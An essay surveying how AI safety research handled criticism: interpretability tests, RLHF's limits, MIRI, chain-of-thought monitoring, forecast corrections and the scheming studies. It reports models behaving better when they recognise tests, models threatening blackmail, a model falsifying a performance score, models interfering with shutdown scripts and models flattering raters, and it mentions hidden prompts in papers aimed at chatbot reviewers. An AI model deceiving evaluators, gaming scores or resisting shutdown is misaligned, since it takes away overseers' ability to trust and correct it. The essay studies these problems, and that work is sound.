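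A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to recover the directions. It approximates the activations x by a sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each d is a direction that the SAE has learned and each z is the strength of that direction in the current text. There are typically 16 to 64 times as many directions as numbers in x. If x̂ stands for the sum and no z is negative, training pushes down

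‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Given a contract to sell a horse, an ideal SAE would assign positive strengths to directions for legal language, horses and a few other concepts, and zero to the rest.

In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah of Anthropic presented work on overlapping concepts as the foundation for understanding whole models. This appealed to safety researchers because it might give them a way to detect scheming. In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to study the basic science of SAEs.

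Critics had already published objections to interpretability research. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, criticised a list of ways interpretability might make AI safer. Neel Nanda, who had written the list and now leads the DeepMind team, gave feedback on the essay. In the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic said the work explained little of how models perform so well, but granted that it is hard to be confident a new field will fail. This uncertainty gave researchers a fair reason to continue until somebody ran a decisive test.

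### The test at Google DeepMind

Because nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, researchers had judged SAEs mostly by how accurately they reproduced activations using few directions. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a different kind of test. They reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already help with a simpler task that mattered to people outside interpretability.

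The task was to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples, including disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with disguises absent from the training data.

The team compared SAEs with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, so a probe can easily pick up accidental patterns in those examples. The team expected a detector built from a few SAE directions to rely on the relevant concepts instead, and therefore to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

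Instead, the linear probe did better than the SAE detectors. The score was the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single SAE direction could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 directions could, but it still did worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe that used the SAEs' approximation of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one that used the original activations, so the SAEs were also losing relevant information.

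The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs. While inspecting the SAE directions, the team noticed one that responded to question marks, and realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data before the final comparison, and the fix presumably helped the linear probe too. Because the SAEs had exposed this flaw, the team still recommended them for exploring data and puzzling behaviour.

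Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone would not have changed their plans. They also cited negative results from other projects. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match several apparent advantages of SAEs. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers recalled that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough alternative, which discouraged them because "we really wanted SAEs to win". Their study and that of Smith and colleagues are not fully independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. But both men had put a lot of work into SAEs, so any bias would more likely have favoured the method.

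The team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research and suggested that the field was investing too much in it. Transformer reports a complaint from natural language processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability tend to reinvent existing methods, and in this case an established method beat the new one.

### A less ambitious goal

DeepMind's team later questioned more than SAEs. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. He thought identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful if developers also had other safeguards. That December, the team announced a general change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its researchers would start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task to stand in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

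They also wrote that they had learned little from their first six months of work on SAEs, because they had improved the accuracy of the approximation without knowing how much accuracy anyone needed. The new goal is less ambitious but easier to fail, which makes it unlike a repair that protects a theory from evidence.

Their main example came from Anthropic, whose tests had found no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this much simpler technique.

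### Was mechanistic interpretability misguided?

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott wrote in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the problem went far beyond SAEs. They likened tracing a model's individual components to forecasting the weather from single molecules. They also argued that an advanced model takes up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If an explanation that short captured everything the model did, nobody would need such a large model, so it must leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

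The argument about size is a strong objection to the hope of understanding a whole model at once, but a weaker objection to explaining one decision, since we can say why a driver braked without describing the driver's entire brain. The essay also cites the field's history of false starts. For example, saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a model to its answer, but a 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random values.

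Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study how patterns across many components correspond to broad properties such as honesty. Hendrycks helped to develop this approach, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Their essay appeared two months after DeepMind retreated from SAEs and cites that retreat as evidence, so the essay can't have caused it. But the linear probes and simple subtractions that DeepMind came to favour are close to what Hendrycks recommends.

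Among interpretability's defenders, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted in April 2025 that it could provide something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Christopher Potts of Stanford replied that biologists study living things without despair, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people designed them and can inspect every part. But in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) conceded that he still had no success story in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, staff noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, which came out shortly afterwards, is a better candidate for the success story Potts lacked.

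A researcher at OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that a method people understand is more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least to give some warning before it fails. As evidence of progress, he noted that in 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen large components, called attention heads, to explain one simple behaviour. His team could now explain similar behaviours with about half a dozen much smaller parts. But his team had trained new models to be easy to interpret, so the comparison favours the newer method. He admitted that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise.

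A reader replied that full understanding is probably impossible even for a single question, because a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that spoils the answer. The reader added that defenders who settle for merely reliable explanations are close to the practical approach they criticise. But another reader warned that, under that approach, developers who train a model until a warning signal disappears may remove the signal and leave the problem. Someone who worries most about this has reason to keep funding deeper research even while simple tools work better.

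### Interpretability in 2026

Further tests have strengthened the case against SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen. In their more realistic setting, where some directions appeared much more often than others, the SAEs reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

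The team then held parts of some SAEs at or near random values while training the rest. On real language models, these versions scored 0.87 for how easily people could interpret their directions, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. For changing specific facts in a model's answers, they scored 0.73, against 0.72. Researchers therefore can't use the standard scores to prove that SAEs find something real, the same weakness the 2020 study found in saliency maps. SAEs may still do so, because even the partly random versions learned something during training.

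*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) reviewed 138 studies and concluded that findings conflict partly because researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for different tasks and compare them with different alternatives. In one study on controlling which language a model answers in, a direct method scored 84.5 and an SAE method scored 42.3, although the two operated on different layers of the model. This fits DeepMind's view that direct methods are better when researchers know what they are looking for, and SAEs are more useful when they don't.

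SAEs therefore remain in use. Google DeepMind has released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of interpretability tools, and *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) uses SAEs to monitor conversation topics. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, published a practical guide to SAEs in September 2026. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people were working full-time on practical interpretability. This rough estimate suggests that DeepMind's approach had a following.

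Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a striking recent result from a method that doesn't use SAEs. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the method finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to write that word later. Researchers can then see which words' patterns are active, even if the model never writes those words. When they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appeared before the model answered 8. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6, so the pattern was part of how the model reached its answer.

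Anthropic also tried the method on safety problems. Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a test designed to elicit it, but the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while it processed the scenario. When researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. In an audit of another model, Opus 4.6, the pattern for "manipulation" appeared while the model was falsifying a performance score.

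These patterns account for less than a tenth of the activity in the model, so the result supports the hope of partly understanding models much more than the hope of fully understanding them. Researchers also have to interpret a word such as "manipulation", and Anthropic calls the tool imperfect. But the method has already had the kind of outside check that Navaie looked for in ten alignment papers and did not find. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) report in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Anthropic invited comments from independent experts and that Nanda replicated some of the findings on a model that anyone can download. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example.

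### Why RLHF survived its critics

RLHF starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

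In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. They hoped people could teach AI systems goals that nobody knew how to write down. Christiano also saw the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as a basis for later ones in which AI would help people judge work too difficult to judge alone. In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to train language models to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

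Safety researchers disagreed about whether this was good news. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy argued in July 2022 that a sufficiently capable model trained on human approval would learn to deceive the people rating it whenever deception earned more approval than honesty. After ChatGPT's success later that year, others complained that safety researchers had given companies the technique that made chatbots good enough to sell, and so sped up the race to build more powerful systems.

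Christiano replied in January 2023 that somebody had to try the simplest approach before researchers could build better ones. He accepted that RLHF had sped up AI somewhat, but thought companies would soon have adopted it anyway. He argued that holding RLHF back would have hidden what models could do and led to a more sudden jump later. His claim that companies would have adopted it anyway is plausible, but the less early research sped up commercial progress, the less it may have brought forward the safety benefits too.

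Experiments supported the worry about approval. In October 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used one reward model in place of human judges and trained others to imitate it. They then used an imitation to pick the best of many answers. As they chose from more answers, the imitation's score kept rising, but the original judge's score rose and then fell. Their results closely followed the curve

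R = d(α − βd),

where R is the original judge's score, d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the quality of the imitation. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. A better imitation delays the fall but doesn't prevent it.

In July 2023 Stephen Casper, Xander Davies and colleagues published the standard list of RLHF's problems, based on more than 250 papers. They separated problems that better versions of RLHF might solve from more fundamental ones. Among the fundamental problems, people can't judge answers to very hard questions, and a persuasive model can mislead them. A single score also can't represent the preferences of people who disagree, and a model may behave badly in new situations even if every reward in training was correct. Casper and colleagues advised developers to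 combine RLHF with other safeguards and to disclose more about how they used it.

The leading defenders of RLHF didn't dispute the main point. Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and said that methods relying on human supervision, including RLHF, would not be enough. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed the problem in much less capable models by giving people a few minutes to check answers to reading and programming questions. RLHF made the models more convincing but no more accurate, and people accepted wrong answers more often.

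Companies responded by extending RLHF. In late 2022 Anthropic began using a model guided by written principles to provide some of the feedback. Developers have since added automatic checks for tasks with clear answers, such as mathematics and programming. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, but it can still lead models to flatter users. When GPT-4o became too flattering in 2025, OpenAI reported that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and kept training on human preferences.

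### Why MIRI gave up on its mathematics

MIRI's agenda never had a commercial use. In 2014 its researchers set out to develop a theory of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions, accept correction and trust its own future versions. They thought engineers would need this theory before they could safely build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky later compared AI developers to people who try to reach the Moon by building bigger rockets, without knowing the physics needed to aim one.

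One problem in this work was how an AI system could trust its successor. Suppose a system will replace itself with an improved version only if it can prove that the new version will act well. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one must prove that whatever the new one proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a mathematical system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A system that could prove this statement for every P could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. The old version could safely trust only a successor that used a weaker system of proof, so the AI would lose some ability to reason with each improvement.

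In 2016 MIRI published its best-known result, logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as market prices, which are good enough if no trader with realistic computing power can keep making money from them without risking large losses.

Most machine-learning researchers doubted that MIRI's theoretical work would help, because modern AI systems learn from data and no theorem connected an ideal reasoner to a trained network. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked outside experts and its own technical advisers to review MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda was less likely to reduce the risk than other research it might fund. A year later, Open Philanthropy viewed MIRI's work more favourably, partly because a leading machine-learning researcher had praised its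 result on logical induction. The new result changed some critics' views, but most remained unconvinced.

MIRI began to change course in 2016, when it announced a second agenda closer to machine learning. From 2017 it put much of its effort into new projects, most of them secret. In December 2020 it said these projects had largely failed and were no longer promising enough to be its main focus. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments stopped the AI race. The public response to warnings about AI in 2023 had also convinced it that people would listen. Its mathematical team left a few months after the 2024 change.

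In these statements MIRI blamed slow research and fast progress in AI rather than its critics' arguments. Outsiders never saw the secret projects, so they can't judge how much evidence the failure of those projects provides about other approaches. MIRI concluded that the whole field would probably fail, but a critic could reasonably conclude only that a small group had chosen an unproductive approach. Some researchers elsewhere, including Alex Altair's small group, still pursue the mathematics.

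### Reading the chain of thought

Supporters of chain-of-thought monitoring said early on what would make it fail, which supporters of the other methods had rarely done. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, with about 40 authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, universities and non-profits. The paper argued that today's models often need to write out their intermediate steps to solve a hard problem, so a harmful plan that takes a lot of reasoning would tend to appear in the text, where a person or another model could notice it.

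They described the opportunity as fragile, and named developments that could end it:

- Developers may rely more on training that rewards only results, which gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning readable.
- They may reward reasoning that looks good, so that the text stops reflecting how the model reached its answer.
- Training on final answers may change the reasoning indirectly.
- New kinds of model may reason internally without writing anything down.

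The paper recommended that developers measure how well monitoring works, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. This gave outsiders a way to judge the method later, which they never had for MIRI's secret projects.

Critics objected that a model's written reasoning was never a reliable record. Experiments had shown by 2023 that a model could give a plausible explanation that left out what had influenced its answer. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) concludes that researchers also need to check what happens inside the model. Anthropic's spider example supports this, since the model completed an intermediate step that it did not write down. Defenders reply that a monitor only needs to catch warning signs, and that longer and more dangerous plans are harder to carry out without writing them down. Their argument holds only while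 models still need to write out such plans.

The evidence at first favoured the defenders. In December 2025 OpenAI published a set of tests and reported that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used had not noticeably made its models harder to monitor. In September 2026 it reported that monitorability had decreased. The position paper had warned of such a decline, so it isn't refuted by one. But the decline weakens any plan that relies on the chain of thought staying readable, and it strengthens the case for tools that look inside the model.

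### Experiments, essays and sales

Researchers responded faster to failed experiments than to written criticism. Segerie's essay came out about a year and a half before DeepMind changed course on SAEs, and the team did much of its SAE work in between. The team announced the change together with its test results. MIRI kept its mathematicians for about eight years after machine-learning reviewers criticised their work. A researcher can answer an essay by saying that the method needs more time, but this is harder to say about a test that she designed herself and expected the method to pass.

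But critics may have helped bring about such tests. In early 2023 Casper argued that researchers should judge interpretability tools by how well they work on practical engineering problems, which is roughly what DeepMind's team did two years later. In its December 2025 statement, the team credited people in academia and the safety community with helping it reach its conclusions. Written criticism can influence which experiments people run, and the timing of the final decision doesn't show that influence.

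Commercial usefulness helped RLHF keep its support, because companies had a reason to pay for it even after safety researchers agreed that it was not enough. But commercial uses don't always protect a method. Amodei's case for interpretability included its use in decisions that companies must legally be able to explain, and Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* promises AI systems that developers can design intentionally, yet DeepMind still cut back on SAEs when a cheaper tool worked better. A method can also last without customers, as MIRI's mathematics did for a decade with support from donors. There was also a stronger reason to keep RLHF than SAEs or MIRI's mathematics, because RLHF improves the behaviour of present models, whether or not it works on future ones.

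Chain-of-thought monitoring will be a more revealing case, because safety and sales may soon conflict. Readable reasoning helps developers find faults and has few drawbacks for them while models reason best in writing. If a model that doesn't write out its reasoning turns out to be faster or more capable, a company that follows the position paper's advice may have to sell a slower or less capable model.

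## Are errors in studies and forecasts corrected when critics find them?

AI safety researchers have corrected bugs, a misleading graph and a misreported survey result within weeks or months of a critic pointing them out. They have been slower to change the assumptions behind a forecast or how they interpret an experiment, partly because these are harder to prove wrong.

### Where criticism happens

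In peer review, other researchers check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, so even an obscure paper gets a few critical readers. But reviewing in computer science is demanding and unpaid, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly pass the job to ChatGPT. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has condemned this and has banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a chatbot to recommend acceptance. Most machine-learning researchers now post an unreviewed version, called a preprint, before a conference accepts the paper, so readers have often seen the important results before reviewers' objections could change them.

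Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, a writer has to earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say a job in alignment is not enough. This requirement probably keeps the discussion well informed, but it favours people whose work already appeals to the members.

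AI companies' internal reviews of staff papers can keep awkward results from the public, but they are a poor way to find mistakes. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that in these reviews, most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would be perceived, not whether it was correct.

The main advantage of forums is speed, because readers can post a long technical objection the day they find an error and the authors can answer underneath. But no editor makes the authors reply, and a post that attracts no interest may get no critical readers. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has warned that unsupported claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to dismiss its writers as overconfident amateurs. If those academics stay away, the forum loses some of the people best able to find errors in its posts.

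### The AI 2027 forecast

The *AI 2027* scenario, released in April 2025, came with a computer model to forecast when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. That June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

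Much of the critique concerns the simpler of the model's two methods, which extrapolates METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured in skilled human work, that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. The forecasters started from 15 minutes in 2025, with a first doubling in 4.5 months. In one version, to which they gave 45% of the weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The second took 4.05 months, the third 3.65, and so on. In total, n doublings take

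4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The total time for n doublings stays below 45 months however large n is, so the curve fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years. The table compares this curve with steady growth. It leaves out any speedup from AI helping with research and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months, if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months, if each is 10% shorter |
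|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | about 131 working years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 30 | about 134,000 working years | 135 | 43.1 |

On such a curve, the difficulty of the target hardly affects the forecast date. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. AI would take more than two years to get from the lower figure to the higher one with steady growth, but less than eight months on the accelerating curve. The starting point doesn't affect when the curve reaches infinity either. When a Reddit user cut the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave a median date of 2035.

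The AI Futures Project answered at length that December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. That is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10% less time.

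They gave two reasons to expect acceleration. First, an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point if such a system is ever to exist. Second, long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI system that can handle a task of 1,000 years should need relatively little improvement to handle one of 2,000.

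The first argument is reasonable, but it doesn't say when the acceleration will start. Lifland guessed that it would become substantial at tasks of weeks to months, and he thought the chosen curve was probably too steep for shorter ones. titotal showed that two accelerating curves with very different forecasts fit METR's results almost equally well. One reached infinite task length by 2030, and the other reached only tasks of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data, but concluded that it should have given acceleration more than 45% of the weight, which moved it further from titotal on this central objection.

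titotal had more success with the code. When he ran the model backwards, it implied that AI research in 2022 had moved at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI, which makes no sense. The cause was a bug. The model assumed that AI was multiplying the speed of research by 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 once superhuman coders existed. It set the halfway value at √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply this method only to the gain over unaided research, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median date nine months later.

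titotal also discovered that a graph the authors had shared as their prediction did not come from the model. They apologised, relabelled it, and later found another bug in it themselves. They maintained that the correct curve would have made METR's newer results look like stronger evidence for short timelines, so the mistake had weakened their case. The critic made a mistake too. He accused the authors of leaving a parameter out of their write-up, and withdrew the charge when they showed him where it was.

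The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing the problems the critics had raised, and a few the authors found themselves, moved the median date for a superhuman coder with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Project calls this sort of revision normal, but it almost doubled the expected wait from the date of publication, from 28 months to 55. The authors had first replied, in a forum comment, that the criticisms would not significantly move their overall median. Lifland later added a note that they might.

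Readers disagreed about what the errors meant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the substance of titotal's critique, but in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* he argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. He also thought the word "bad" in the critique's title was unnecessary. titotal had argued that nobody should base major decisions on a model with so little support, and declined to offer a forecast of his own. *The practical value of flawed models* praises his technical work but finds him much too confident in his philosophical conclusions.

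Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast, since someone who ignores AGI when deciding whether to go to law school is in effect assuming that it is far away. He is right that ignoring the question isn't neutral, but this doesn't show that a detailed model is better than a rough guess. One forum reader objected that if forecasters choose a curve and its parameters by intuition, they might as well draw the graph by hand. The best answer is that other people can test the parts of a published model, which is how the critics found the bugs.

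### The replacement model

In 2025 the authors moved their forecasts later. They then replaced the model, and in 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier again. The first version of the new model still relied on time horizons. Their second update of 2026 added AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, estimated that the uplift was 2 and would have to reach 20 before AI could automate coding. He expected the gain over unaided work, which is the uplift minus 1, to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This calculation avoids the old model's most awkward feature, an infinity, but it depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows precisely. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study. With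 that figure, the gain would have to grow from 0.04 to 19, which would take about 44 months. His estimate of 2 draws partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who he thinks probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three measures gave him nearly the same date. He had chosen the inputs for each, so their agreement is less impressive than agreement between three separate teams would be. The authors said that they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but that they might still have favoured their existing views without noticing. Lifland made his own forecast later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes. This adjustment was smaller than the one he had made for the original model, because the new model was better tested.

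The authors themselves estimated that AI had progressed at about 70% to 90% of the speed that *AI 2027* described. If progress continued at 75% of that speed, AI would automate coding in mid-2027. The scenario has so far been too fast but roughly on track, even though the model published with it had serious bugs. The authors' judgement may have been better than their code. At publication, Kokotajlo's overall median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, both later than the August 2027 that the time-horizon method gave.

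### A share reported as a probability

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first report from its LEAP panel. The institute had asked what percentage of the panel's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios for AI progress as the best match for what had happened. But it reported the average expert's answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, with a 23% chance of the "rapid" scenario and a 28% chance of the "slow" one.

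Suppose a panellist is certain progress will be moderate but expects her colleagues to be divided. She predicts that 23% will choose "rapid", 49% "moderate" and 28% "slow". A second panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. If he gives the average of these outcomes, he also answers 23% for "rapid". The report would have described both as giving rapid progress a 23% chance, which is true only of the second.

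A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the first objections on 14 November, within days of the report. The reader complained that even the slow scenario was demanding. In it, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. The panellists had no slower option. A researcher at the institute replied that the phrase "best matching" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The researcher agreed that the report should have included that phrase, but maintained that the institute could present the results as probabilities.

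On 20 November the reader explained the difference between a share of votes and a probability. The physicist who had criticised *AI 2027* agreed and raised it with the institute. By 2 December the institute had revised the report and its forum announcement to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

The number stayed the same, but it was no longer an answer to the question most readers cared about. The error had less effect on the institute's larger claim, that its experts expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies, because that claim also drew on questions about jobs and mathematics. The reader, who had been unable to convince the institute alone, thanked the physicist for doing so. The institute may therefore have made the correction partly because of who objected, or simply because a second person did.

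### Chimpanzees and scheming models

A study's interpretation is harder to correct than a sentence in it. In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who also works at the UK's AI Security Institute, and several colleagues published a critique of research on AI scheming. They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers then had made much of striking moments, such as when the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Herbert Terrace, who had trained a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed the recordings and concluded in 1979 that Nim had mostly been responding to his teachers' prompts and copying their signs.

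Summerfield and his colleagues made four main charges against the scheming studies:

- Researchers rely too much on anecdotes about a model's most alarming behaviour.
- Many experiments lack a control condition, a version without the supposed cause that would show whether the behaviour occurs anyway.
- Researchers have no clear theory of what scheming is and what would count as evidence against it.
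- They describe models in words such as "pretend" or "want", which assume the human-like motives that the experiment is supposed to test for.

In a passage that Transformer quotes, they also write that most of these papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a community that already expected AGI soon. They thought this created a risk of groupthink. They did not argue that scheming was impossible or unimportant.

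Defenders of the experiments can reply that anecdotes matter more in safety than in the study of apes. If a model tries to disable its overseers once, developers know that it can happen. But a single case can't show how often it happens or why, and developers need to know why before choosing a remedy. The charge about theory is harder to answer, since the counting argument for expecting scheming had already become much less convincing.

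A control helped clarify a disputed result from shutdown tests that same summer. Palisade Research had reported that some models interfered with a script that was about to switch them off in the middle of a task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown came first, the interference stopped. Palisade then tested more models with many different wordings. Several newer ones still sometimes interfered when explicitly told not to, but how often they did so depended heavily on the wording. The added tests made self-preservation a less convincing explanation for the first result.

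Some researchers also became more careful about their terms. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule, as a proxy for scheming. People can agree more easily on whether a model broke a rule than on whether it has a secret aim. The researchers also tested whether models behaved better because they recognised a test, and found that they did. Their paper still had "anti-scheming" in its title, but the new controls and wording meet some of Summerfield's demands. The timing alone doesn't prove that he caused these changes, since the researchers may have planned the work before the critique appeared.

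### METR's correction

Many forecasts, including the *AI 2027* model, use METR's estimates of time horizons, so an error in them can spread widely. In March 2026 METR published a correction that cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In January it had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, at a 50% success rate, so the correction lowered that estimate by at most 64 minutes.

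Lowering the newest values also makes the trend less steep. The January table gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months before Opus 4.5. Growth from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months means a doubling every 3.7 months. If the later figure falls by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, and the earlier one stays the same, the doubling time becomes 4.3 months. Extrapolating from these two models to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, would then give a date about four months later.

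A proper forecast would use more than two models, but the example shows why forecasters need to know about even modest corrections to a widely used measure. METR's correction did not overturn its main finding that time horizons have been doubling every few months.

### How the four cases compare

| Case | Time to correction | How people could check the work | Effect on the headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
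| AI 2027 model | Six months to a full reply, with some clarifications earlier | Public code and a bounty for errors | Median moved 27 months later; 2027 still possible |
| LEAP report | 12 days after the reader explained the error | The report printed the exact question | Same number with a different meaning |
| Scheming studies | No single correction; new tests within months | Other teams could run similar tests | Less confidence about motives; some of the behaviour remained |
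| METR's time horizons | About two months after the January table | METR published the old and new values | Recent values up to 20% lower; rapid growth remained |

How quickly each error was corrected seems to have depended on how clearly someone could demonstrate it and how much work it took to fix. Nobody could reasonably dispute the wording of LEAP's question, and the institute only had to rewrite its description of the results. *AI 2027* accepted the coding errors but still had to work out what the model would have forecast without them. It kept its view on the shape of the curve, which no test could settle.

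Even an open correction may not reach everyone who saw the original. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note to its website explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI and that its median estimates were somewhat later. Many of the million people who visited the site that spring had probably formed their impression by then.

These cases don't show how often researchers correct their errors, because somebody found the error in every case. Three of the four also involve organisations that had published enough detail for outsiders to check. A mistake in a company's unpublished research, or in a forum post that nobody read closely, would not be in the table.

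### A proposed code for alignment research

Navaie proposed a code of conduct in July 2026 that would make checking a routine part of alignment research. Its eight principles ask researchers to:

- register their plans in advance and release their data and code;
- report failed results, funding and conflicts of interest;
- claim no more than the evidence supports;
- have an independent team try to break any major safety claim;
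- keep their data and models usable by others;
- publish hostile reviews alongside the main paper;
- keep an up-to-date list of what they don't know;
- separate speculation from fact.

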